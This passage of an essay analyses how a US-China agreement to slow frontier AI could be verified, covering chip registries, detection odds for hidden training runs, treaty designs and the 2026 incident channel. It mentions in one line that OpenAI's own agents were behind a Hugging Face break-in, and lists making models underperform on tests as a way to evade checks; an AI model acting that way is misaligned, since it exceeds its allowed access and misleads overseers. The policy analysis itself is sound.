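| Stock of advanced chips | Registered chips, counted on site | Smuggled chips, or chips from an undeclared factory |
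| Size of a training run | Computing time used by one job | More efficient methods, or more computation after training |
| Computing power for AI research | Records of what each cluster does | Describing research as work for customers |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | Hiding the model, or making it underperform |
| Waiting time between models | Dates when a lab finishes and first uses each model | Concealing a model, or advancing in many small steps |

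The first two are the easiest to check because they concern large physical objects. They are also the furthest from the waiting period Amodei wants, which is in the last row.

### What inspectors could see

Belfield notes that many steps in making an advanced AI chip have only one to three suppliers, while goods subject to nuclear export rules have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Each chip could carry a unique number in an international registry. Owners would report every sale, and inspectors would check a random sample.

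Inspectors can detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small sample. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 1% of them. If inspectors try to locate 300 of the registered chips, chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). If the country has moved only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%.

**Data centres and power.** The number of chips determines how long a secret training run would take and how much electricity it would need. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip since 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. With cooling and other equipment, each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts. For a run of 10^26 operations:

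| Chips | Power | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 megawatts | 4 years |
| 8,000 | 11 megawatts | 1 year |
| 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month |

Satellites can photograph a large data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, but a 45-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary factory. Larger training runs are much harder to hide. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses.

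A state could also cheat by training a forbidden model in a declared data centre, on machines that are supposed to serve customers. Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before any frontier training run, and later seek approval. Auditors would compare these notices with anonymised reports of how the chips were used. One proposed technique sends a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, which matters to companies that fear spies.

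Inspectors will eventually have to visit in person to count chips and check them for tampering. Neither government will want the other's officials near its best models. Each could admit inspectors from an international agency, or have its own embedded evaluators do the inspections and exchange findings with the other side. The second option is easier to accept but requires each side to trust people the other has chosen.

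### What they could miss, and for how long

Inspectors can sample only the chips in the registry. A country with 50,000 undeclared advanced chips, either bought before the registry began or made domestically, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. Visits to its registered data centres would not reveal the run.

States have broken arms control agreements when inspections were absent or too limited. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and went on to run a vast secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its extent from a defector in 1989. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until after the 1991 Gulf War, even though the agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites. The agency then obtained wider rights to visit undeclared sites.

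The IAEA also sets its timetable for detecting diversion by how quickly a state could turn the diverted material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but allows up to a year for material that needs much more processing. An AI agreement would need a similar estimate of how long a hidden cluster would take to produce something dangerous.

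If inspectors and intelligence services together have a 50% chance each month of noticing a breach at a declared site, they have an 88% chance of noticing it within three months. At a secret site, where the monthly chance might be 10%, the three-month chance is only 27%, and a breach would stay hidden for ten months on average. In the repeated two-lab game, cheating was not worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery exceeded 62%. At these detection rates, monitoring would deter cheating at declared sites but not at secret ones.

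That is too pessimistic about detecting large training runs. Labs passed 10^26 operations in early 2025, so a country that wanted to overtake everyone during a pause would need a bigger run. A run of 10^27 operations would take the 50,000 hidden chips about 19 months. Even if the chance of discovery were only 10% a month, it would add up to 86% over that time.

It is too optimistic about everything that needs less computation, such as post-training. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduced the computation needed for GPT-5 about ninefold. With the same saving, 3,600 chips could match the 10^26 run in three months on 5 megawatts. Research on such methods needs even smaller experiments. A treaty that counts chips could therefore slow the growth of the largest models while automated research continued almost undetected.

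### Designs for an agreement

Belfield adapts two institutions from nuclear energy. One, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, would promote research and share its benefits while checking that each country regulated its frontier labs. It would grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models together, and governments would then agree on safeguards. The agency would begin by monitoring compliance and later try out inspections of data centres.

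The second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would do for chips what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear technology. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join if they couldn't get such chips elsewhere.

That condition is least secure for China. The US already denies China the best chips, and China is building its own. Washington could offer to relax export controls in return for inspections. But Chinese companies hardly buy the H200, so Washington would have to offer a better chip, which would shrink the American lead. The offer also loses value as Chinese factories improve. The design looks more useful for keeping third countries from hosting unregulated labs.

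Belfield also proposes that the US and its allies train frontier models in a joint project and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Qing Yuan would presumably see this as another exclusive club. The plan assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous computing power, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less attractive if they didn't. The plan could also take years or decades. For comparison, Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

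Other designs rely less on institutions:

| Design | Why a state would hold back | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | Approval from the agency, and a share of the benefits | Needs access to other countries' labs |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Access to the best chips | Weak hold over a country that makes its own |
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Fear of losing control | Somebody must decide when it ends |
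| Threat of sabotage | Fear that a rival will wreck the project | A mistaken attack could start a war |
| Mutual restraint and resilience | Reassurance, and less to fear from a rival's lead | Reassurance still needs evidence |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe deterrence through the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, and because states expect this, they don't try. Root's model gives a reason to doubt this, because the states in it go beyond threats. Deterrence would also need much of the same monitoring as a treaty, because a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found and may attack a harmless one by mistake.

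In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. A country that could withstand a rival's AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, would have less reason to panic when the rival pulled ahead. A government can also start building resilience on its own.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. A shorter race might shorten the period in which each side fears a surprise from the other. It would also leave less time for safety work, so the idea appeals mainly to people who worry more about war than about losing control of AI.

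### The incident channel of September 2026

The two governments have agreed to far less. On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the system would cover incidents that threaten national security. They describe experts as hopeful about cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

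Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed that week. It ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). But the two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

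The announcements do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. There would have been nothing to report over a hotline during the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. A government may also decline a call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

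The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said the same day that the US opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump may see no contradiction between the two positions, since two governments can agree on guardrails without a global regulator.

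Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. Xinhua's report of the meeting did not mention this promise. Nobody outside an army could easily check whether it was kept. It also concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how quickly labs develop it.

The September and November announcements set no limits on chips, training runs or automated research, and they include no inspections or penalties. Limiting the speed of AI development would require all of these, along with some agreement on export controls. The new American curbs moved away from such an agreement, and analysts expect them to strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

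Washington and Beijing could still use the channel for more than news of accidents, such as advance notice of their largest training runs. In 1988 the US and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Each government could check the training notices against its own satellite images and other intelligence, and so learn how far it could trust the other before either accepted a limit. The notices would not slow anyone down. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
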